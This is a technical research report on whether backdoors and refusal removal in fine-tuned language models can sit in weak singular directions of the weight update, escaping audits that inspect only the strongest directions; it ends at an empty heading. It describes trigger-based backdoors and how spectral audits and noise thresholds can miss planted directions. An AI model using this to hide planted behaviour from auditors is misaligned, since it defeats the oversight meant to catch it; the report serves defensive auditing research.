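# Can harmful behaviour hide in the low-energy tail of a fine-tuning update?

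## What does an audit of an update's largest directions examine?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a narrower purpose. A developer takes a base model with public weights (the numbers, arranged in large matrices, that determine its outputs), trains it on new examples and publishes or sells the result. The fine-tuning update is the weights after this training minus the weights before it. Some auditors look for planted behaviour by splitting the update into directions, ranking them by strength and examining only the strongest. It is not yet known whether harmful behaviour can sit among the weak directions, which such an audit skips.

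Many models might need checking. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face held more than 3 million AI models at the start of December 2026, and developers had built over 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

### What the auditor has, and what might be wrong

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, state the usual assumptions for auditing a fine-tuned model when the auditor can download its base model. The base model was benign, and whoever fine-tuned it used data that included poisoned examples. The auditor has both sets of weights but none of the poisoned data, and knows neither the planted behaviour nor the input that triggers it.

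A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In Khilar's (2026) *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question starts with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and from these the model learns to agree with the user, right or wrong. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 100% in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly. The backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 88% for Khilar's models, so the owner doesn't notice that anything is wrong.

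Prompting a model and checking its outputs rarely finds such a trigger. Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. A trigger can also be a topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

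Auditing the weights is attractive because they contain the backdoor whether or not anyone types the trigger. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) describes a team that orders an update from a supplier, together with a short statement of what the update should change. The team has to decide before deployment whether the update does anything else. In Bulut's main test case, when the trigger is present, the model writes code that sends its web requests to a different host.

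Refusal removal is a change to the weights that makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Some of their makers retrain the model to comply, while others edit the weights, without any training, to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. An auditor can subtract the base weights in either case, so the same analysis applies. Refusal removal usually has no trigger, so anyone can detect it by giving the model a few harmful requests, but it is difficult for a hosting platform to do this for thousands of uploads. Refusal removal can also be combined with a backdoor, as in one that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to remove refusals only when the word "BadMagic" appears.

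These audits require a genuine base model. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested an audit for refusal removal. The audit failed on both models tested when the declared base was itself an altered copy, because the difference between the two sets of weights was then smaller. The experiments on weak directions mostly assume that the base is genuine.

### Splitting the update into directions

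A language model contains hundreds of weight matrices, and the analysis treats each one separately. For one matrix, write

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

When the model processes text, the matrix takes in a list of numbers x and outputs another list. After fine-tuning, that output is W_base x + ΔW x, so ΔW x is what fine-tuning adds to the matrix's output for that input.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

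ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each vᵢ is an input direction of length 1 and each uᵢ an output direction of length 1. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The number σᵢ is the singular value. Multiplying by an input gives

ΔW x = Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)uᵢ,

and this formula describes three steps. The product vᵢᵀx measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ. The singular value σᵢ multiplies that amount. The result then goes out along uᵢ. Petrowitsch and colleagues accordingly treat vᵢ as an input pattern, σᵢ as a gain and uᵢ as the direction that the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present. One such pair, with its singular value, is a singular direction of the update.

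The usual measure of a direction's size is its energy, the square of its singular value, σᵢ². An update's total energy is Σσᵢ², which equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in ΔW. A direction's energy share is its energy divided by that total. For example, if an update has three directions with singular values 10, 3 and 1, their energies are 100, 9 and 1, and their shares of the total are 90.9%, 8.2% and 0.9%. Because the singular values are squared, the third direction has a hundredth of the first's energy, although it stretches its input a tenth as much.

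The head of an update is its k strongest directions, and the tail is all the others. Truncation keeps the head and drops the tail. With k = 1, truncation turns the example into 10u₁v₁ᵀ and discards 9.1% of the energy; with k = 2, it discards 0.9%. The auditor chooses k, and the boundary does not correspond to any feature of the update, so a direction in one auditor's tail can be in the head for another auditor who chooses a larger k.

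This report often uses two measures of how concentrated an update is. The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. It is 110/100 = 1.1 in the example and would be 3 for three equally strong directions, so a low value means a concentrated update. The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the energy, which is one in the example. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that measures like these can disagree about the same matrix because they weight the strongest directions differently. For example, an update with a few strong directions and a very long tail has a low stable rank but a high energy rank.

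Energy depends only on the update matrix, not on which inputs reach it or what later layers do with its output. A direction with 0.9% of the energy may therefore account for more or less than 0.9% of the change in behaviour.

How long the tail can be depends on the kind of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, so the update to a matrix with m rows and n columns has as many directions as the smaller of m and n, commonly about 4,000 in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. To train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, the developer freezes the original matrix and trains two thin ones, B with r columns and A with r rows. Their product BA serves as ΔW and has at most r directions with a singular value above zero. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, trained adapters with r between 16 and 256. An auditor who examines 20 directions per matrix sees all of the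 smallest of these adapters and under 8% of the directions in the largest. Small adapters may therefore have no tail where behaviour could hide, so the question matters most for full fine-tuning.

### Why auditors start with the strongest directions

A top-k audit examines only the k strongest directions of each update, and the values of k in use are small. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four directions per matrix and translate each into a ranked list of words. Bulut keeps 16. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, keep 20 and flag inputs that produce unusual activity along them. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, 20 is about 0.5% of the total.

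These auditors also focus mainly on the last matrix in each layer's attention block and the last one in its feed-forward block. The outputs of those two matrices go straight into the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer adds to and that the model uses to compute its next word. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect a fine-tune that changes only other matrices. Examining more directions in the same matrices would not fix this limitation, which is separate from the problem of the tail.

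The case for examining the largest directions is partly empirical. Zhong and Raghunathan started from an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity most along the top singular directions of the update. They expected the same of other things a model learns, including backdoors. Detectors in the older literature on image classifiers also relied on large singular values. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists a layer's top-k singular values among the features a detector can use to judge whether a model is backdoored, though it computes them from the weights rather than from an update.

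There is a theoretical argument too. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a proof that, under certain assumptions, a signal shared across the training examples ends up in the top singular directions of ΔW. The proof treats the update as a sum of contributions from N examples and splits that sum into three parts:

- a shared signal confined to k directions, which grows in proportion to N;
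- the average contribution of the task itself, which also grows with N, but which the proof assumes to be spread over many directions, so that it is weak along any single one;
- random variation between examples, which partly cancels and grows only with √N.

If the shared signal is strong enough to outweigh the other two parts of ΔW, the k strongest directions of ΔW are nearly the same as those of the shared signal.

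This is a good reason to look at the head first, but it does not guarantee that a backdoor will be found there. The proof averages the strength of the shared signal over all the examples, and a backdoor may appear in only a few of them. In one of the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, the trigger accompanied 20% of the instructions. In the proof, a signal present in a fifth of the examples is a fifth as strong as the same signal present in all of them. If a signal is too rare to outweigh the ordinary task, the theorem does not determine where it lies.

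Examining every direction would also take far more work, because a person or another model has to interpret each one, and there are thousands per matrix. Watching more directions also produces more false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false alarm rate of their monitor is at most roughly 2t/n, where t is the number of directions watched and n is the number of inputs seen so far. Watching all 4,096 directions of a matrix instead of 20 would raise that bound about two hundredfold.

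These reasons apply even if the head holds less than half of the update's energy, as it may. In three of Bulut's updates to a small model, the 16 strongest directions held only 15% to 19% of the update's energy in the typical feed-forward output matrix.

### Inspecting, truncating and deleting

Researchers use the ranked directions in three ways, and a behaviour that depends on the tail has a different fate under each.

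The first approach is inspection, in which the auditor examines the update's largest directions and draws a conclusion, and the model then runs with the full update. The methods of Petrowitsch, Bulut, and Zhong and Raghunathan all begin this way. The weights part of Hurtado's audit is the narrowest, since it takes only one number from each matrix, the strongest direction's share of the energy.

The second is to run only the truncated update. Sun and Troitskii replace each fine-tuned matrix with

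W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ

and use the resulting model without further training. Their purpose was to remove misleading shortcuts that a model had picked up from its training data. They were not looking for sabotage, but the operation would have the same effect on anything else that needs the tail.

The third is to delete selected directions and keep the rest. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, do this for models that answer questions about images, where the trigger is a visual pattern. They briefly fine-tune a clean copy of the base model and compare its strongest input directions with those of the suspect. They then delete the suspect's directions that have no close counterpart in the clean copy. If the columns of a matrix D are the directions to delete, the repaired matrix is

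W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ.

Yang and colleagues choose D from within the span of the k strongest input directions. The tail's input directions are perpendicular to that span, so the subtraction leaves the tail unchanged.

In the example with singular values 10, 3 and 1, suppose that k = 1 and that a harmful behaviour depends entirely on the third direction.

| Practice | Directions that run afterwards | The harmful behaviour |
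| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect direction 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | works, and the auditor has not looked at it |
| Run the truncated update | 1 | disappears, along with anything useful in 2 and 3 |
| Delete direction 1 | 2 and 3 | still works |
| Delete direction 3 | 1 and 2 | disappears |

A harmful behaviour hidden in the tail can therefore escape an audit of the largest directions, but truncation removes it by discarding the tail. Deleting individual directions helps only if the defender picks the right ones, which is hard when the search covers only the largest. A cautious user could truncate every update before running it, but this would also remove any legitimate learning in the tail. The example is simpler than real cases, where a behaviour may need strong and weak directions together, spread over many matrices.

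The same operations can test where a behaviour lies. An experimenter who knows the trigger can remove the tail and measure the attack success rate, then restore the tail, remove the head and measure again. The tail is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives without the head. A top-k audit is most likely to miss the behaviour when the tail is both necessary and sufficient, but a behaviour for which the tail is only necessary may also be hard to recognise from the head.

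Does harmful behaviour fall in the tail by itself, when whoever planted it gave no thought to the audit? And can an adaptive attacker, who knows the audit and trains the model to pass it, put it there? Experimenters can answer the first question by measuring backdoored and refusal-stripped models that already exist. Bulut assumes an attacker who does not know the method, so those detection rates bear only on the first question. Even if every ordinary backdoor turned out to lie in the head, an adaptive attacker might still be able to put one in the tail.

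## Can directions with small singular values change behaviour much?

A weak direction matters to an auditor only if it can change what the model does, and its singular value settles only part of that. Write a for an activation, the list of numbers that reaches a weight matrix while the model processes some text. The update adds

ΔW a = Σ σᵢuᵢ(vᵢ·a)

to the matrix's output, with vᵢ·a again measuring how much of the activation lies along vᵢ. The output directions are perpendicular, so the squared length of this addition is Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·a)². Each direction contributes its energy multiplied by a factor that depends on the input.

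If an activation has components of 0.2 along v₁ and 8 along v₃, the strongest direction of the earlier update, with singular values 10, 3 and 1, adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the output. The weakest adds 1 × 8 = 8, although it holds only 0.9% of the update's energy. An unusual input, such as one containing a trigger, could in principle produce an activation that lies mostly along a weak direction, even if activations from ordinary text have almost no component along it.

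*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that projecting one input direction out of a matrix removes exactly one of these terms from the matrix's output.

A direction's effect on behaviour also depends on its output. Khemais models a choice between two answers as the sign of a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, with weights w. Direction i shifts the score by σᵢ(vᵢ·a)(w·uᵢ), so its singular value is only one of three factors. A weak direction whose output points along w can therefore shift the score more than a strong one whose output is perpendicular to w, which doesn't shift it. The answer changes only when the shift exceeds the margin between the two options, which singular values don't measure. A small shift is enough on a prompt where the model is nearly undecided.

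### Many weak directions at once

Suppose an update has 20 directions with σ = 1 and 1,000 directions with σ = 0.2. The 20 strong directions (the head) have a total energy of 20 × 1² = 20, and the 1,000 weak ones (the tail) have 1,000 × 0.2² = 40. An auditor who examines only the head would miss two thirds of the update's energy.

If an activation of length 1 is spread evenly over all 1,020 of this matrix's directions, the square of its component along each is 1/1,020. The head's output then has squared length 20/1,020, or about 0.02, and the tail's has 40/1,020, or about 0.04, so the tail's output is about 1.4 times as long. If an activation of length 1 lay entirely along one of the 20 strong directions, the head would add an output of length 1 and the tail would add nothing.

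Real activations are not spread evenly, so the example doesn't predict how a real tail behaves. But an experiment by Altaf shows that an update spread across many directions can greatly change behaviour. Altaf took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and added random Gaussian noise to its matrices, with the same total energy in each matrix as the real post-training update. Such noise has no dominant direction. In a 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix, the strongest direction holds about 0.1% of the energy. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%.

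That is damage rather than a planted skill, and the noise was large, about 13% of the size of the weights. The result still shows that an update without strong directions can be harmful.

Altaf also kept the real update's singular values and replaced its directions with random ones. Accuracy fell to 5.8%. The real update, with the same singular values, turns the base model into a working assistant that scores 64.5% when prompted in its own chat format, so the singular values alone do not determine the behaviour. Altaf also trained one model on pairs of answers labelled by preference and another on the same pairs with half of the labels swapped. The two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, but the first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, which is chance.

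### The limit on what a tail can do

The mathematics does forbid something. The tail's contribution has squared length Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·a)², summed over i > k. No singular value in that sum exceeds σₖ₊₁, and the squares (vᵢ·a)² add up to at most |a|², the squared length of the activation. Hence

length of the tail's contribution ≤ σₖ₊₁ |a|.

The tail can change that matrix's output by a length b only if its largest singular value, σₖ₊₁, is at least b/|a|, where |a| is the length of the activation. For example, if the activation has length 50 and the behaviour needs a change of length 5, the tail must have a singular value of at least 0.1.

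This limit does not depend on the number of tail directions. In the example above, the limit is 0.2 for an activation of length 1, and the evenly spread activation already reaches 0.198. Adding ten thousand more directions with σ = 0.2 would not raise the limit.

An auditor can compute σₖ₊₁ from the weights without knowing the trigger. The limit also gives a reason to put the strongest directions in the head. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) cites a classical theorem by Eckart, Young and Mirsky, which shows that no approximation of a matrix by k directions leaves behind less energy or a smaller worst-case effect than the one that uses its k strongest directions.

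But the limit depends on the absolute size of a direction's singular value, while a top-k audit selects directions by rank. Suppose a behaviour depends on a direction with σ = 0.1. If every other direction in the update is weaker, it ranks first and any top-k audit includes it. If ordinary training has also produced 20 harmless directions with σ = 0.5, it ranks 21st and has at most 0.2% of the energy. An audit of the top 20 directions would then miss it, even though its effect on the output is unchanged.

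A single tail direction can hold at most 1/(k + 1) of the energy, because at least k others are as strong. That limit is 4.8% for an audit of 20 directions and 20% for an audit of four. Instead of choosing directions by rank, an auditor could examine every direction with σ above a set threshold, but in some matrices this would mean examining many more directions.

### Adding up across layers

A floor of this kind is hard to choose because the effects of a model's many matrices accumulate in the residual stream. A model with 32 layers and two matrices per layer that write to the stream has 64 places where an update can contribute.

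Suppose the target is again a total change of length 5 and, for simplicity, that each matrix receives an activation of length 50. A single matrix would need a singular value of 0.1 to produce this change. If all 64 matrices contribute equally in the same direction, each contribution needs a length of only 5/64, or about 0.08, which requires a singular value of about 0.0016. If the contributions are perpendicular to one another, their total length grows only with the square root of their number, so each matrix needs a singular value of about 0.0125. A limit on singular values that rules out a large change from one matrix may therefore not rule one out for the whole model.

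Accumulation also complicates tests that delete one component at a time. Khemais constructs a case in which the model answers correctly when its score is negative. The score is −1, and each of several components contributes −0.5. Removing any one component raises the score to −0.5, which leaves the answer correct, but removing three raises it to +0.5 and makes the answer wrong. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that none of them was needed.

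Contributions may also oppose one another. Khemais trained small transformers to look up the value for a key, with a marker indicating whether the key was genuine or scrambled. In one network, deleting a single direction from an attention head made the model unscramble genuine keys, and so return the wrong value, on 93% of the inputs tested. When Khemais also deleted directions from the feed-forward block in the same layer, the model answered correctly on 99.7% of the genuine keys but made the opposite error on 97.7% of the scrambled ones, looking them up without unscrambling them.

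Simple addition is an approximation, because the layers between a change and the model's answer are nonlinear. The limit σₖ₊₁|a| is exact for one matrix and one activation, but a change in an early layer alters the activations that later matrices receive. Most models also rescale the residual stream before each block, so a change of fixed size has less effect when the stream's norm is large. A later matrix can then multiply the change by up to its largest singular value. Khemais notes that the product of these factors over many layers is not guaranteed to be less than one.

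For an attention head and the feed-forward block that follows it, Khemais derives the correction to simple addition. One part of the correction is proportional to the deleted contribution, and the remainder grows at most with the square of that contribution if the block's curvature is bounded. Across 39 combinations of deletions in five small networks, the additive model predicted the edited network's answers less well where the correction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). These were toy networks, and the deleted directions were the few that carried the difference between genuine and scrambled keys. Weak directions make smaller changes, so the additive approximation should be better within a single block, but this may not hold for small changes across dozens of blocks.

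### When noise conceals a planted direction

So far the auditor has been able to see every direction and has merely chosen not to look at some. A direction can also be too weak for singular value decomposition to find at all. Suppose an update consists of Gaussian noise plus one planted direction:

ΔW = θpqᵀ + N.

Here q is the planted input direction, p is its output direction and θ is its strength. The entries of the m by n matrix N are independent random numbers with standard deviation s. This noise also has singular directions, and the planted direction has to stand out from them. For a large matrix, the strongest noise direction has a singular value close to s(√m + √n), called the noise edge.

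Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that a related problem has a sharp threshold. They considered M samples of N variables whose variance is 1 in every direction except a few. The largest variance estimated from the samples separates from the rest only if one of the exceptional variances exceeds 1 + √(N/M). With as many samples as variables, an exceptional direction must therefore have more than twice the ordinary variance. If no variance exceeds the threshold, the largest estimate approaches the value it would have if all the variances were 1.

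Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi derived the corresponding result for singular values. In the notation used here, a planted direction separates from Gaussian noise only if

θ > s(mn)^(1/4).

For a matrix with m = n = 4,096 and s = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.0001 × 64 = 0.0064. The noise edge is 0.0001 × (64 + 64) = 0.0128.

A planted direction can stand out even when it is weaker than the strongest noise, because noise adds to its singular value. In a square matrix with threshold t, a planted strength θ above t appears as a singular value of θ + t²/θ, which equals the noise edge when θ = t and rises as θ grows. The direction that the decomposition returns is a blend of the planted direction and noise. The squared overlap between the returned and planted directions is 1 − t²/θ², where 100% would be a perfect match. The table applies these formulas to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

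| Planted strength θ | Largest singular value found | Squared overlap with the planted direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0064 or less | 0.0128 | 0% |
| 0.0080 | 0.0131 | 36% |
| 0.0096 | 0.0139 | 56% |
| 0.0128 | 0.0160 | 75% |
| 0.0192 | 0.0213 | 89% |

Just above the threshold, an auditor could in principle detect a planted direction but would recover it poorly. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, showed that the best singular-value cut-off for recovering a square planted matrix is (4/√3)s√n. Here that is about 0.0148, which is 15% above the noise edge. Keeping a direction that barely clears the edge gives about five times the squared error of leaving it out, because it points so far from the planted direction. This is a problem for auditors who translate directions into words, as Petrowitsch and colleagues do, because the words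 would come largely from noise.

Below the threshold, the overlap between the leading singular directions and the planted direction shrinks to zero as the matrices grow. The planted direction is spread thinly over many singular directions, so examining all 4,096 one by one would not help much either.

The planted direction can still change the output, however. If θ is 0.006, just under the threshold, and the activation has length 1 along q, the planted part adds 0.006 to the output along p. The noise adds slightly more in total, 0.0064, but it is spread over 4,096 output dimensions, so only about 0.0001 of it falls along p. Someone who knew p and q could therefore measure an effect about 60 times larger than the noise along p, but an auditor using this decomposition to search for them would find nothing.

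Such an effect is small in any one matrix, only 0.3 for an activation of length 50, so a large change in behaviour would usually require many matrices to contribute. An auditor can then combine evidence across those matrices. Suppose that 64 matrices of this size each contain a planted direction with the same output p. Placed side by side, they form one matrix with 4,096 rows and 262,144 columns, and the planted parts combine into a single direction √64 = 8 times as strong. The threshold for the wider matrix is only about 2.8 times as high, so the combined direction separates from the noise once θ exceeds about 0.0023, roughly a third of the threshold for a single matrix. If the outputs differ from layer to layer, combining the matrices helps less, but the effects also add up less.

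### Why real tails are not pure noise

These thresholds are exact only for idealised noise, and they depend strongly on the shape of the noise spectrum. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also work through a random rotation, a matrix whose singular values all equal 1. The threshold there is zero, so any planted direction separates, however weak. A direction of strength 0.1 raises the largest singular value to about 1.05. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026), which treats the analogous problem for eigenvalues, shows that the shape also affects how much an auditor learns at the threshold. For some shapes, the overlap with the planted direction jumps straight to a positive value instead of growing from zero.

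Whether the individual entries are Gaussian matters less. In simulations by Gavish and Donoho, the theory's predictions of recovery error were useful for several other distributions and for quite small matrices. They became inaccurate when the number of planted directions was a sizeable fraction of the matrix's dimension, as with four directions in a 50 by 50 matrix. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) models a training step as a few learned directions added to random weights, and notes that a different theory applies when the number of learned directions grows with the network. The simple formula may therefore not apply to a behaviour spread over hundreds of directions.

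A more basic difficulty is that the theory assumes the noise is unrelated to the planted direction. In a real update, the same training examples produce both the head and the tail, and the weak directions can contain things the model has learned. Altaf compared thirteen published updates with Gaussian matrices of the same size and total energy. Depending on the update, an average of 22 to 243 singular values per matrix exceeded the largest one that such noise would produce. In a typical matrix from any of these updates, a top-20 audit would therefore leave out some directions that are too strong to be this kind of noise.

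Part of a tail can also be rounding error. Developers usually publish weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds every number, and the errors end up in the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. In the update from the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Altaf found that only 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. A weaker direction may still come from training, but its strength isn't evidence that it does.

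Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning uses weak directions, though it comes from complete weight matrices, not updates. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) describes an experiment with BERT, an older language model, on yes-or-no reading questions. Removing the small singular values before fine-tuning had little effect on the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it severely. A complete matrix and its update have different weak directions, so this result does not locate the learned behaviour in the update's tail. It does show that the size of a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance in a fine-tuned model.

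Low energy alone doesn't prove that a direction is harmless or that it is a good hiding place. The weakest directions may be leftovers that no input activates and no later layer uses, and even a useful one has an effect limited by its singular value. Altaf deleted the weakest 17% of the directions in the Qwen3-0.6B update, which held 1.1% of its energy, and accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems changed by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error. This result fits a tail full of leftovers, but it also fits a tail containing a direction that responds only to a trigger, since none of the 300 problems would include the trigger.

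## How much of a real update lies outside its largest directions?

The weakest sixth of the Qwen3-0.6B update held almost no energy, but the tail in a top-k audit starts much earlier, after the fourth or twentieth direction. Several groups have measured the energy beyond that point, and their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups used different measures.

### Counting directions and weighing them

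Altaf fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, updating all the attention and feed-forward weights. The main run used 10,000 instructions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Altaf then computed the singular values of each update matrix (the Qwen model has 168 update matrices) and summarised these values with five measures of how many directions the update uses.

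These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, so Altaf computed the same measures for pure noise, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives the averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B as percentages of the largest possible number of directions. Here pᵢ is a direction's energy share, and qᵢ is its singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.

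| Measure | Definition | Instruction update | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count | number of directions with σᵢ at least 1% of σ₁ | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 1/p₁ | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The update is at 97% of full rank by the threshold count, which makes it look almost like noise. But its stable rank, computed from the same singular values, is 4.5 times lower than that of noise.

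A made-up update with 1,000 directions shows how this can happen. Suppose ten directions have σ = 10 and the other 990 have σ = 2. Every direction passes the 1% threshold, so the count is 100%. The total energy is 10 × 100 + 990 × 4 = 4,960, and the strongest direction has 100 of it, so the stable rank is about 50, or 5% of the maximum. A large square matrix of Gaussian noise would have a stable rank of 25% of the maximum. The threshold count gives a weak direction the same weight as a strong one, while stable rank depends only on the ratio of the total energy to the strongest direction's energy. Both measures are correct, but an auditor needs the head's share of the energy, which neither gives. In this example, the ten strong directions hold 20% of the energy.

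The real update has the same general form. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% for noise. Without that direction, the stable rank is still only 12.6% of the maximum, against 44.0% for noise, so a single outlier doesn't explain the gap. The singular values fall slowly after the first few directions. To cover 90% of the energy, an auditor would have to examine about 54% of the directions, or roughly 485 in a matrix with 896.

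The threshold is arbitrary. If a direction counts only when its singular value is at least 10% of σ₁, the update's rank drops to 79% of full rank, while the rank of noise drops only to 96%.

Earlier reports that updates are "high rank" come from measures that count directions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. In one attention matrix, about 2,000 of the 4,096 directions were needed to reach 90% of the weights' energy, and the update had a similar spectrum. After 0.25 billion tokens, the updates already had an energy rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter, and this rank grew with further training. They analysed only continued pretraining and warned that instruction tuning might give lower ranks. Altaf's 54% for instruction tuning suggests that the type of training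 makes little difference by this measure.

They also found that adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produces a spectrum like that of the fine-tuned matrix, and concluded that fine-tuned spectra are unremarkable. But they compared the spectra of the full weight matrices, whose large singular values barely change when the update is small, so the comparison could not have revealed a few strong directions in the update.

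*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. The updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, although between 68.5% and 96% of the stored weights had not changed. A sparse update can easily have full rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 update that adds the same amount to every diagonal entry and changes nothing else alters 0.02% of the weights and has 4,096 equally strong directions.

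Altaf's pattern also holds in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their threshold counts are all between 91% and 99%, while their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The amount of training doesn't obviously explain this variation in stable rank. The released instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 28%, nearly three times that of Altaf's own instruction-tuning run on the same base, and Altaf does not know why.

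Updates that produce specialised models have long tails too. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examined the update that turns Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model. The mean effective rank was 478 in the attention matrices and 1,522 in the feed-forward ones. It was highest, at 1,742, in the feed-forward output matrix, one of the two matrices that top-k auditors mainly inspect.

Outside language models, how widely an update spreads across directions depends heavily on the task. Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuse or Relearn?* that adapting the weather model Aurora at its original resolution produced updates with an effective rank of about 15% of the maximum. Adapting it to a finer grid raised this to 53% in the attention layers and 76% in the feed-forward layers. An audit that checks only the k largest directions, with k fixed, can therefore cover very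 different shares of two updates to the same model.

### Similar shapes from different training data

If a planted behaviour gave an update an unusual spectrum, an auditor could flag the update from its singular values without interpreting any direction. To test whether the content of the training data affects the spectrum, Altaf repeated the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, on Python code and on the same articles with their words shuffled. He kept the optimiser settings and the number of training tokens the same.

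| Training data | Stable rank, Qwen | Top direction's energy, Qwen | Stable rank, SmolLM2 | Top direction's energy, SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Noise | 43.6% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning Qwen on instructions, Wikipedia or code produces updates with nearly the same shape. On SmolLM2, the three updates differ by more than repeat runs do, so the data has some effect, but instruction tuning falls between the other two.

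Surprisingly, the scrambled text produced the most concentrated update on both models, even though a model can learn little from it beyond how often each word occurs. Altaf tested one explanation, that the strongest directions simply push the output towards frequent words, but the instruction and code updates also had such directions. The result remains unexplained, but it means that an auditor can't take a very dominant direction as evidence that someone trained a specific behaviour into the model.

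Preference training produced the same result. In the experiment with swapped labels, the model that learned real preferences had a stable rank of 5.3%, and the one that learned nothing had 5.5%. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the energy in the first model and 5.7% in the second.

The data does change where the directions point. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of Qwen updates, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space. Two runs on the same kind of data scored between 0.26 and 0.32. Runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code still scored 0.20 to 0.22 against each other, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. But the similarity was close to zero when Altaf compared these whole updates entry by entry, including signs. The shared part therefore seems to consist of directions that fine-tuning uses regardless of the data. If so, some of the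 k directions in a top-k audit contain little information about what this particular model learned.

The signed comparison also separated real preferences from swapped ones. Two runs with real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084 to each other. Their similarities to the run with swapped preferences were lower, at 0.001 for one and 0.040 for the other, which used all the same pairs as the swapped run. An auditor could use such a test only with a trusted reference update.

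The spectrum of the difference between two models' weights doesn't establish that the models are related. Altaf first subtracted the main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model from the version after supervised fine-tuning, and got a stable rank of 7.7%. But those two models didn't share an initialisation. The true parent was a checkpoint on another branch of the repository, and subtracting it gave a similar stable rank of 8.0%. The mistake was clear from the cosine similarity between the weights, which was 0.00 for the unrelated pair and 0.995 for the right one.

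### Reinforcement learning and preference tuning

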